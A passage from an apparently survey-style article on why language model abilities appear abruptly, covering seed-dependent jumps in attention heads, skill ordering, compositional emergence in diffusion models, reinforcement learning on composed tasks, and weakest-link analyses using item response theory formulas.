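Smooth curves can also hide abrupt changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss during a training run into components and grouped tokens whose components changed in similar ways. Many groups matched a grammatical construction, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The groups' ordinary loss curves were smooth, but some components changed suddenly. This is evidence about how networks learn, but it doesn't show when a step becomes usable, because a component of the loss isn't a success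 rate.

### Attention patterns and jumps within a training run

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the internal cause of jumps in usable abilities. They took Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The models had to do four things:

- complete the second copy of a string of numbers;
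- finish a word that had appeared earlier in the text;
- continue a numbered list;
- work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as having the ability if its most probable next token was correct at the end of training. They then searched its saved checkpoints for the first one that gave the right answer.

The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of a 143,000-step run. According to the companion article *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the probability of the correct token in the copying task stayed near zero for most of training in one 410-million-parameter model, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. The timing of this rise differed widely between seeds. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger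 models also learned earlier on average.

To find out what had changed during a jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after it. They focused on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. They ran the earlier checkpoint but forced one head to use the attention pattern it would have in the later checkpoint, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. After testing every head this way, they replaced the patterns of the most influential heads together, up to 16 at a time, which recovered most of the jump. For copying, the influential heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, and the model needed both.

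The experiment changed only the attention patterns, so the rest of the computation must already have been in place in the earlier checkpoint. But the two checkpoints are close together, so the comparison can't show how gradually the rest developed.

The test also used single prompts. The same model learned to solve different prompts for the same copying task at different times, even though the prompts relied on overlapping sets of heads. The success rate that matters for a step in a task is an average over many prompts, so it must rise more gradually than the curve for any one prompt.

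Baherwani and colleagues then trained small models on artificial tasks where they already knew the right attention pattern. In one, each of 16 output bits was the parity of three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in a series of jumps, one output bit at a time, and in the jump they examined, two attention heads switched from attending to all the inputs to attending to the right ones. In the other task, the model predicted the next state of a row of cells, each of which depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. The model learned smoothly on short rows. On longer rows, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the heads towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

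These results suggest that learning is abrupt when a network must find a rare pattern before anything else it learns can help. Size may matter because each extra head is another chance to find the pattern, and more heads did lower the final loss in both tasks. All the language models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary, so it is uncertain whether the same bottleneck holds back harder steps in larger models.

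### The order in which skills arrive

If single skills appear suddenly, when each one appears depends partly on the others. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two sparse-parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. Under the quantization model, the rarer task should take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

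Their explanation concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's parameters. One optimiser, SignGD, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the errors only to set the direction. While errors on the common task are large, they determine the direction for almost all parameters, and the network makes no progress on the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, errors on the rare task determine the direction instead. Under plain gradient descent, the contributions of the two tasks add up, so the network can make progress on the rare task before it has learned the common one. In a simplified simulation, the delay with plain gradient descent grew in proportion to the rarity of the rare task, while with SignGD it stayed constant. Adam, a popular optimiser in deep learning, fell between the two.

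In the limiting case, called the domino model, a network learns one skill at a time and each takes the same time t₀. The k-th skill improves steadily from time (k − 1)t₀ to kt₀. The first skill therefore goes from 10% to 90% of its final level over a ninefold increase in training time, while the tenth does so between 9.1t₀ and 9.9t₀, an increase of only 9%. The tenth looks much more abrupt on a logarithmic time axis only because its learning starts later. Skills are learned strictly one after another when some are far more common than others, but in simulations with milder differences in frequency, they overlapped and improved more smoothly.

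Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the account. They derive that the time to learn a skill should be proportional to

(difficulty, given the skills already learned) / (share of examples that need the skill).

A common skill can come late if it depends on something the network has not learned yet. In one study, a network was trained on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty but different frequency. More frequent tasks generally came first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). Each task's loss dropped sharply over training time, while the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop for one task. The study also included networks of ten widths, but used them to test how the average loss scales. It leaves open whether complex skills in natural language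 are discrete.

Real language models learn tasks in a fairly stable order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The researchers chose to measure order rather than sharpness. A stable order is compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found if the gaps in timing between tasks are larger than the differences between seeds.

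Average timing may even be predictable for some abilities. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) models the number of training updates before they appear as a constant times a power of the batch size times a power of the context length.

### Two clusters of training runs

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size, differing only in their random seed. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one successful and one failed, which bears directly on whether the ability appears abruptly as models get larger.

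As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average result and the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose much more smoothly. The exception was on the longer numbers, where no two-layer network did well but some three-layer networks did very well. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a minimum capacity below which no seed can succeed. They found a similar limit in a counting task, where one-layer networks never handled longer sequences, however wide they were. The minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a curve based on one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

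Networks of different sizes start from unrelated points even when they share a seed, so in a curve with one run per size, each result is an independent draw. Suppose the share of successful runs at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, a 41% chance of seeing a larger network fail where a smaller one succeeded, and a 2% chance of seeing all five succeed or all five fail. Different researchers would see the jump at different sizes, although the chance of success rises evenly with size.

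Zhao and colleagues looked for the same clusters in larger models. Training many of them from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained each model further with 80 seeds, on data that was 10% MMLU exam questions. The smaller models split into two groups. One group got almost no answers right because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. All the larger models scored at about that level or higher. The smaller models also stopped splitting when the training data included more exam questions. This is good evidence that one step, the answer format, can be all-or-nothing in a single run, but two sizes are too few to show how wide the transition is.

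Larger networks can also vary more from one training run to the next. In a third task, networks turned statements into questions, and the test sentences distinguished the correct grammatical rule from a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb. Most networks with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each consistently applied one of the two rules.

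### From training time to model size

A simple calculation connects the two kinds of abruptness. Suppose that the typical training time needed to acquire an ability falls as N^−b with model size N, and that the slowest tenth of seeds need at least R times as long as the fastest tenth, whatever the size. If all models train for the same time, the share of runs that succeed rises from 10% to 90% as size grows by a factor of

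R^(1/b).

This formula doesn't include how long the jump takes within a run. So even if every run acquires the ability instantly, the curve across sizes is gradual when seeds differ a lot or when size does little to speed up learning. With R = 4, for example, the width is 100-fold if a model ten times larger learns twice as fast, but fourfold if it learns ten times as fast.

But developers usually train larger models for longer, which makes the rise sharper. If training time grows in proportion to size, the exponent becomes 1/(b + 1). The 100-fold width in the example then shrinks to about 2.9-fold in size, or 8.4-fold in training computation. The same ability can therefore look gradual in an experiment with a fixed training time and rather sudden in a series of commercial models.

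The experiments give only rough values for R and b. Baherwani and colleagues show that timing varies and that larger models learn earlier, but ten seeds per size are too few to measure the fastest and slowest tenths of runs well. Wang and colleagues compared three runs and found that the same token's loss fell at similar times in each, which would mean a small R and a sharp rise. But their examples were ordinary tokens of text, and abilities that depend on finding a rare attention pattern may vary much more in timing.

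## Training experiments on combined abilities: does the whole wait for the slowest part?

A task that needs several abilities may become possible late because all of them improve slowly, or because one lags behind the others. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure each ability separately while a network trains. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using drawings with only three properties.

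### Drawing a small blue triangle

Researchers trained a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise in stages, to draw one shape on a blank background. A code specified the shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), giving eight combinations. The 5,000 training images showed only four of them: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The hardest test was the small blue triangle, which differs from every trained combination in at least two properties. Each of the other three unseen combinations differs from a trained one in only one property.

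In each epoch, or pass through the training data, the model drew 50 images of each combination. Simple classifiers checked shape, size and colour, and an image counted as correct only if all three were right. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the 4th epoch, but the model strongly favoured red until about the 10th. Around the 20th, it began to use blue in unseen combinations one change away from the training data. It did not start to draw small blue triangles until around the 40th, and then it did so suddenly.

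Okawa and colleagues call this multiplicative emergence, because the success rates for each property multiply to give the final accuracy. They suggest that the same effect partly explains the jumps in large models. But their separate curves for the three properties point to a single limiting ability. When accuracy on the small blue triangle rose, the model had long since learned shape and size, so the product of the three success rates nearly equalled the success rate for colour. Accuracy rose suddenly because the model suddenly got better at using blue on this shape, and Okawa and colleagues describe colour as the bottleneck. For the small red triangle, the bottleneck was shape.

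The model's training data included blue circles, and the model could use blue in some new combinations about 20 epochs before it could draw a small blue triangle. Its success rate for colour therefore depended on what else it had to draw, so measuring that rate on circles would have given a misleading estimate for triangles.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) explain why colour came last by how much each property changes the image. Red was the majority colour in training, but that can't explain the order, because circles and large shapes were just as common if the four trained combinations were equally frequent. When the researchers increased the contrast between red and blue, the model learned colour faster, and when they increased the difference between large and small, it learned size faster. If size had the stronger effect on the image, a model asked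 for an unseen small blue circle first drew a small red one. The researchers could therefore choose the limiting ability by adjusting the images.

A check on photographs of faces only partly supported the original findings. Okawa and colleagues again saw later progress on combinations further from the training data, with one exception, and the model was slow to generate the less common gender correctly. The classifiers for gender, smiling and hair colour were only 96%, 86% and 95% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, even perfect images would have passed all three checks only 78% of the time.

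### A toy formula for several abilities

To explain the sudden rise, Okawa and colleagues use a simple model of learning. Each of n abilities has a probability p of being learned in any one training step, and the network never forgets it. As in the quantization model, an ability is either present or absent. The probability that a network has learned one ability by step t is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so the probability that it has learned all n is

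P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

They conclude that learning becomes much sharper as n grows. Solving the formula for t shows in what sense this is true. With p = 0.01, the results are:

| Number of abilities | P reaches 10% | P reaches 90% | Steps between | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 10 | step 229 | 219 | 22 |
| 3 | step 62 | step 335 | 273 | 5.4 |
| 10 | step 157 | step 454 | 296 | 2.9 |
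| 100 | step 376 | step 682 | 306 | 1.8 |

Extra abilities delay the rise and make it look much steeper on a logarithmic time axis. Measured in training steps, the rise takes slightly longer with each added ability, up to a limit of about 307 steps, and it looks sharp only in comparison with the long delay before it.

The formula also assumes that all abilities are equally slow, which doesn't match the drawings. Suppose instead that two of the three abilities are ten times as likely to be learned at each step (p = 0.1), and the third keeps p = 0.01. P then rises from 10% at about step 16 to 90% at step 229, a ratio of 14 instead of 5.4. In this model, having one slow ability makes the curve more gradual than having three. One slow ability can produce a sudden rise only if its own curve is sudden, and nothing in the formula explains why it would be.

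The two curves also measure different things. P is the share of many networks that have learned every ability by a given step. In any single network in the toy model, success jumps from 0 to 1 when the network learns its last ability, however many abilities there are. The diffusion model's curve shows the share of correct images during training. The two curves can therefore look alike without having the same cause.

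### Abilities that ordinary requests don't reach

Even the slow colour ability had two parts. Park, Okawa and colleagues trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue ones. With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others failed. To push the model towards blue, the researchers then tried exaggerating the colour in the request and, separately, adding the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal activations. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

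By then the models could evidently draw a small blue circle, but the usual request did not lead them to do it. To find out why, the researchers took the part of a fully trained model that reads the request and put it into earlier versions of the same model. These versions drew the right image starting from about the point in training when the other two methods had begun to work. So the slowest part was learning to connect the request to an ability the model already had.

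A model can score low on a task even when it has the ability the task requires. In one experiment with face photographs, a model had not learned to draw women with hats on request after 2 million training steps, although changing its internal activations could make it draw them. A researcher who saw only the requested images would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability to draw women with hats.

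### Pairs of skills at ten times the scale

The drawing experiments follow one network size over training time. For model size, the most developed account is a theory by Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. The theory treats language as a large collection of text pieces. Understanding each piece takes k skills, which are drawn at random from a long list. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about the pieces that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about the pieces that need both.

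The theory assumes, based on experiments, that loss falls as a power of model size and training data. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model can't know which of several reasonable words comes next. The rest, called excess loss, roughly halves when model size and data both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions shrink at the same rate.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of text pieces. Each piece draws k skills at random, so the mistakes can't fall heavily on a large share of the skills. This guarantees a certain level of competence on most skills. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, makes mistakes on only 5% of pieces. If we join the pieces two by two, at most 10% of the joined pieces contain a mistake, and each needs 2k random skills, or k random pairs. By the same calculation, the larger model has the same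 guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase in model size and data extends the guarantee to groups of four.

In this theory, combining skills delays success without making it more sudden, as in the power-law calculation for equal steps. A tenfold delay for each doubling of the number of skills corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. If success followed the power-law formula, its 10–90 width would be about 28,000-fold for both single skills and groups of four. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because they think performance on most tasks improves gradually.

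The guarantees are lower bounds, so large models may combine skills earlier than the theory requires. Testing pairs of abilities in finished models can show whether they do. But the theory is of little use for studying weakest links, because its guarantees cover most skills, not all. A typical result is that at least 80% of skills have error rates of at most 16%. The remaining skills may have any error rate, so a model can keep failing a task that needs one of them while its average improves. The theory also counts each mistake against every skill that the text piece needs. If a model has mastered four skills and fails because of the fifth, the mistake counts against all five. Arora and Goyal chose this rule because it gives a cautious estimate of competence, but it removes the information needed to find the limiting skill.

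### Looking ahead in number puzzles

Two studies of reinforcement learning come closer to the language models people use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

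The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. Existing training sets contained mostly easy additions and subtractions, so they built a new one that covered 114 patterns of calculation more evenly. Training raised the models' success rate per attempt on four-number puzzles from at most 2% to between 81% and 86%. The models also improved on longer puzzles they had not trained on. Given 32 attempts at each five-number puzzle, they solved 68% to 75% of the puzzles at least once.

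Some patterns remained harder than others. A puzzle with the numbers 8, 3, 8 and 3 and the target 24 has the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The model has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out the more complicated part that follows. Park, Kaur and Arora call this a lookahead bottleneck. The table gives the share of correct answers among those that used each type of pattern, for four-number expressions whose main operation is division:

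| Pattern | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers ÷ one number | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One number ÷ three numbers | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The last two patterns need equally deep calculations, but the one with the complicated part at the end, which requires lookahead, is harder, especially for the smallest model. Park, Kaur and Arora consider lookahead a fundamental barrier, but their figures make it look more like a weakness of small models. The gap between the two patterns is 16 percentage points for the smallest model, then 1 and 3 points as the models get larger. For subtraction, the gap falls from 8 points to 2, and the 7-billion-parameter model does slightly better on the lookahead pattern. That model's results come from its best checkpoints, before its reward began to decline. With further training, it improved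 on lookahead patterns but got worse at the others.

Performance improved on all the patterns in the table, and those that need lookahead finished last. Lookahead mainly slowed the final part of the rise in end-to-end success, as small remaining errors do when most attempts already succeed. It did not hold success near zero until one late jump. The study doesn't show which underlying skills improved, because it tracks the patterns of complete answers. Many puzzles have several solutions, so a model may avoid a hard pattern by using a different solution.

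The difficulty seems to depend partly on the training method. When the researchers instead trained models to imitate worked solutions, the models learned the patterns in a different order. There is weak evidence of a similar preference in mathematical proofs. In the examples first used to train a theorem-proving model, 35% of proofs that split into two parts had the harder part second. After reinforcement learning, the share was 29% in the model's own proofs of the same problems. The evidence is weak because it compares the model with its training examples rather than with its own earlier behaviour, and because it measures how often the model chose such proofs rather than how often they succeeded.

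### Better single operations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested more directly whether better basic skills are enough. They invented four systems of symbolic calculation, based on encrypted directions, a cipher machine, knitting and a Rubik's cube. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 to 12 billion parameters only on single operations, and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations each.

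Before training, a model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these problems at least 12.5% of the time, with a mean success rate of about 60% in this group. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the change to compounding. A model that gets each of five operations right 30% of the time gets all five right only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, which will usually look like complete failure. At 70% per operation, it succeeds 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time.

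The mean of 0.60 is high partly because it covers only problems that had passed the 12.5% mark. The other 77.4% stayed below it, so the mean for all previously unsolved problems must lie between about 14% and 23%. The researchers describe the change as a sharp transition, but comparing success before and after training can't show how quickly it rose in between.

As evidence for compounding, they report correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between success on whole problems and the product of the success rates on the problems' operations. This is good evidence that single operations matter, but it doesn't show that they all improved together, because a large gain in one operation can raise the product as much as smaller gains in all of them.

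Wang, Li and colleagues also found that average success falls geometrically as problems get longer. The strict threshold model can produce the same pattern, so this finding does not settle the question either.

Most individual operations improved, with larger gains on those that had been weak. But some Llama and Gemma models got worse at operations they had previously done well, so a problem that needs one of those operations may acquire a new weakest link during training. The improvements may also have had a shared cause. Rewards started near zero and rose sharply within the 100 training steps, which could happen if a model first had to learn an unfamiliar notation that every operation uses.

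Training on single operations also produces rewards more often. The models made eight attempts at each training problem, and the method learned by comparing them. If each operation has a 30% success rate, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 94% of the time on a single operation, but only 2% of the time on a chain of five. When all eight fail, the method has no successful attempt to reinforce. A very weak step can therefore hold back learning on the whole task, including the other steps, when rewards depend only on the final result.

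### Joining the parts

In other experiments, good basic skills were not enough. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, in which the answer to one problem appears in the next. The model improved substantially if it had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it did not improve at all, even though it had the skills to solve each problem separately.

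*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but the models still struggled with problems that required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training only on the separate skills may not be enough to learn the combined tasks.

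*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an extreme case. Researchers taught language models small skills by training 20 input vectors for each skill, without changing the models' weights. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. When a model had to apply two such skills in one call, its average accuracy was at most 7.6% in each of seven settings. When it wrote out the first result and applied the second skill in a separate call, accuracy was 88% to 100%.

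Multiplying the success rates of the separate skills would have badly overestimated success in one call, because joining them is a required step of its own and was the weakest link here. The second call avoids that step. Training two skills side by side also helped, raising median accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3% in two models. But accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced one block with another that had learned the same operation separately. Ordinary language models learn their skills together in one network, so they may have less trouble joining them.

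These results are compatible with those of Wang, Li and colleagues if the models in that study already knew how to carry out a series of operations, because better basic skills can produce a large gain only when a model can already combine them. The longer problems in that study repeated one kind of operation within a single expression, and doing operations in order is familiar from ordinary arithmetic. The chained problems of Krishnamurthy and colleagues required the model to find an answer and use it in a new problem.

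### What the small tasks leave out

None of these experiments measured a 10–90 width in model size. The drawing experiments and most of the reinforcement learning studies track success during training or compare it before and after. The Countdown study compared three model sizes, but the trained models performed too similarly to show a rise from failure to success.

Small tasks also have parts that the researchers chose in advance. A drawing has exactly three properties, and a classifier can check each one. Nobody has an equally reliable list of the abilities needed to repair a program or check a legal argument. A researcher who divides such a task wrongly may miss one slow ability because it is grouped into a larger category that seems to improve steadily.

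These experiments are evidence that a weakest link can delay the whole, but they cannot show how often one ability lags far behind the rest in real tasks. The researchers could make the model learn colour or size last by changing the pictures. Okawa and colleagues compare their approach to research on mice and fruit flies, and warn against applying the results directly to large models.

Large models also have more ways to work around a weak ability. The diffusion model had to make the triangle blue to succeed, but a language model asked to do a long calculation may recall the answer, write out intermediate results or run a program. If one of these methods improves early, the success rate on the task can rise well before the slowest ability improves.

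## Measurements on finished language models: which component limits the result?

Most people who study a language model get it after training has ended, so they can't watch its abilities develop one by one. They have to infer from test results which ability limits its performance. One approach is to test two abilities separately and then test the model on tasks that need both.

### Abilities tested alone and in pairs

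Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Law of the Weakest Link* with CrossEval, a test of 1,400 prompts. It has 100 prompts for each of seven single abilities (English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long inputs and Spanish) and each of seven pairs, such as coding with reasoning. In each set of 100, 60 prompts are hard, 30 medium and 10 easy.

Many of the prompts have no single correct answer, so the researchers used ratings from 1 to 5. They collected three example answers to each prompt, and two experts rated each example and explained their ratings. The two experts chose the same rating 55% of the time. GPT-4o then rated the answers of 17 models from 2024, using the rated examples as a guide. In a trial on answers the experts had already rated, its ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with theirs. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to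 100.

Zhong and colleagues counted one ability as weaker than another if a model's score on it was more than 3 points lower, which gave 58 combinations of a model and a pair of abilities. In 38 of these, the model scored lower on the two abilities together than on either alone. In the other 20, the combined score lay between the two single scores, closer to the lower one. They conclude that the weakest ability limits the result.

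A breakdown of the published scores shows large differences between the pairs. (These scores give a split of 37 to 21, one case away from the reported count.)

| Pair | Cases | Paired score below both | Average difference from the weaker ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and reasoning | 8 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 8 | 7 | −6.9 |
| Long inputs and coding | 11 | 11 | −6.2 |
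| Spanish and reasoning | 13 | 8 | −1.0 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 12 | 7 | −0.6 |
| Tool use with coding or reasoning | 6 | 0 | +3.4 |

Every number in the last column would be zero if the paired score always equalled the weaker single score. The numbers are close to zero for coding with reasoning and for the two Spanish pairs, but not for the others. The tool-use results don't fit compounding either, because the paired scores are higher than the weaker single score, and a task cannot succeed more often than its weakest required step. The most likely explanation is that the prompts for tool use alone needed more skill with tools than the paired prompts did.

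Differences in difficulty may also explain the low scores on other pairs. Across all models, the average was 65.7 for single abilities and 58.7 for pairs. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant, but some prompts that combine long inputs with coding involve whole code repositories, which may be harder than an ordinary coding question.

The Spanish pairs allow the fairest comparison, because their prompts are translations of the English prompts for reasoning and image recognition. Adding Spanish lowered scores by only about a point on average, so the models evidently have little trouble reading questions in Spanish. When one step is almost certain to succeed, compounding and a minimum rule predict nearly the same score, so this comparison cannot show which one fits better.

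### What scores below both abilities can mean

A paired score below both single scores can result from compounding or from a minimum rule applied to each answer separately. Compounding lowers the score because multiplying two success rates gives a number lower than either. To see how a minimum rule can do the same, suppose the image part of an answer scores 40 points and the reasoning part 80 on half of the prompts, and the reverse on the other half. Both abilities then average 60, but if each answer is only as good as its weaker part, every paired answer scores 40.

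The ratings are also not success rates, since an average of 50 may come from uniformly mediocre answers or from a mix of excellent and useless ones. Claude 3 Haiku scored 51 on image recognition and 57 on reasoning. Multiplying these scores as if they were probabilities would predict a paired score of 29, but the model scored 50. This doesn't rule out compounding among the steps of each task, because the two averages give little information about how often any step succeeds.

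Whether the paired score falls just above or just below the weaker ability depends partly on the judge. It most often fell slightly below with GPT-4o as judge and slightly above with Claude. Scores clustered near the weaker ability with both judges, so that finding is better supported than the 38-to-20 split.

### Raising one ability at a time

Zhong and colleagues also tried changing one ability at a time. They had GPT-4o write a list of principles for answering one kind of prompt well and revise it over 100 rounds, then gave the list to Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With principles for image recognition, Haiku's image score rose by 3.7 points, its reasoning score fell by 1.4, and its paired score rose by 4.6. With principles for reasoning, its reasoning score rose by 2.9 points, its image score fell by 1.0, and its paired score fell by 3.5. Both times, the paired score moved in the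 same direction as the score for image recognition, the weaker ability.

In 10 of the 18 paired scores in this experiment, one ability improved while the other got worse. The paired score followed the weaker ability in 9 of those 10 cases. This is better evidence than the comparison of single and paired scores, because the paired prompts stay the same before and after the change. But image recognition was the weaker ability in all 10 cases. In 5 of them, the paired prompts were Spanish translations of the image prompts, so one would expect any improvement to carry over.

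In the tenth case, Gemini's paired score on images with reasoning hardly changed, even though the lower of its two individual scores rose by about 3 points. The principles for image recognition raised its image score from 56.8 to 63.0 but lowered its reasoning score to 59.9, which made reasoning the weaker ability. GPT-4o had refined the principles using results on CrossEval itself, so some of the gains might disappear on new prompts.

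### Two formulas for combining skills

Researchers in educational testing have formulas for the two main ways in which skills can combine. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be a person's levels in two skills, and let σ be the logistic function used earlier for a single step. In a compensatory model, the skills add up:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where d is the difficulty of the question and the weights a₁ and a₂ reflect how much it draws on each skill. A high level in one skill can make up for a low level in the other. In a non-compensatory model, the person must meet both demands:

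P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties for the two skills. (Fuller versions add a slope for each skill.) This is compounding with a logistic curve for each step.

Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which requires skill with both fractions and equations. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are 0 and both weights are 1. Setting d to 1.86 makes the two formulas agree for someone with a level of 1 in both skills. They then disagree about people with the same total but less balanced skills:

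| Fractions | Equations | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | −1 | 53% | 26% |
| 5 | −3 | 53% | 5% |

Tamano and colleagues analysed what happens when someone fits the compensatory formula to results that follow the non-compensatory one. A student who is excellent at fractions and poor at equations will often fail questions that need both. In the compensatory formula, skill with fractions makes up for weakness with equations, so the fit can account for these failures only by lowering the estimated skills. It lowers the estimate of the stronger skill most. It slightly overestimates students who are near the average in both skills.

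The overall fit may not reveal these mistakes. In earlier simulations that Tamano and colleagues cite, both formulas had similar average errors, especially when people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the other. *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2026) simulates skills that change over time, and the compensatory model again underestimates them considerably. Researchers still seldom use non-compensatory models, mainly because their parameters are harder to estimate.

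A language model with one very weak ability is like the student who knows fractions but not equations. An evaluator who uses the compensatory formula may conclude that the model is mediocre at everything and miss the one ability that needs work. If all abilities improve together as models grow, few models will be this unbalanced, and it will be hard to tell from test results which formula is right.

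### Planning as two abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied both formulas to language models. They gave 1,040 planning questions to eleven models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked in an agent program that let them keep notes in files.

A non-compensatory model with two abilities gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. It predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for both the single-ability model and the compensatory model with two abilities. Non-compensatory models with three or four abilities predicted slightly better but had many more parameters.

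Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as working out which actions are possible and what each one changes. The second concerns which situations can be reached and what must happen in every successful plan. Larger models and those that reasoned step by step were better at the first ability but hardly better at the second. Even the strongest models struggled with the questions that relied most on the second. If even larger models show the same pattern, success on planning tasks that need both abilities will level off because the second ability will limit it.

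The evidence that the two abilities can't compensate for each other is weaker than the comparison suggests. Huang and colleagues used a compensatory formula without weights on the abilities, so only their sum affects the prediction. This is mathematically equivalent to having a single ability, which explains why adding a second ability to that formula barely helped. A fairer comparison would use weights, so that some questions could depend mostly on the first ability and others mostly on the second. The results show that one ability isn't enough to explain the answers, but they don't show how the two combine.

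Some failures may also occur because a model fails to express an answer it has found. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to judge whether proposed answers were valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. There was a similar gap in the drawing models, which could make a small blue circle before they would do so on request.

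### The most demanding dimension of a question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used GPT-4o to rate the demands of 16,108 test questions on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Ratings ranged from 0 to 5 or more. They then tested 15 language models on the questions.

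The curve of a model's success against one dimension includes only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so a question that needs level 3 in logical reasoning and level 4 in scientific knowledge doesn't count towards the reasoning curve. This method attributes failures to the most demanding dimension without assuming anything about whether other abilities can compensate. But it keeps ties, so a question at level 3 in reasoning may also need level 3 in several other abilities. A steep fall in the curve could therefore come from several demands rising together.

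One of the dimensions, volume, separates the length of a task from the difficulty of its parts. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although it requires no more mathematical skill. Zhou and colleagues measure volume as the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for the task. A model can therefore score low on a long test even if it has the skill the test is supposed to measure.

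They also tried to predict success from a simple formula. For each dimension, they subtracted the question's demand from the model's ability and applied the logistic function, which gave a number between 0 and 1. They added a nineteenth number, the chance of guessing the answer, and combined them all into a generalised mean:

prediction = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x₁₉^r) / 19]^(1/r).

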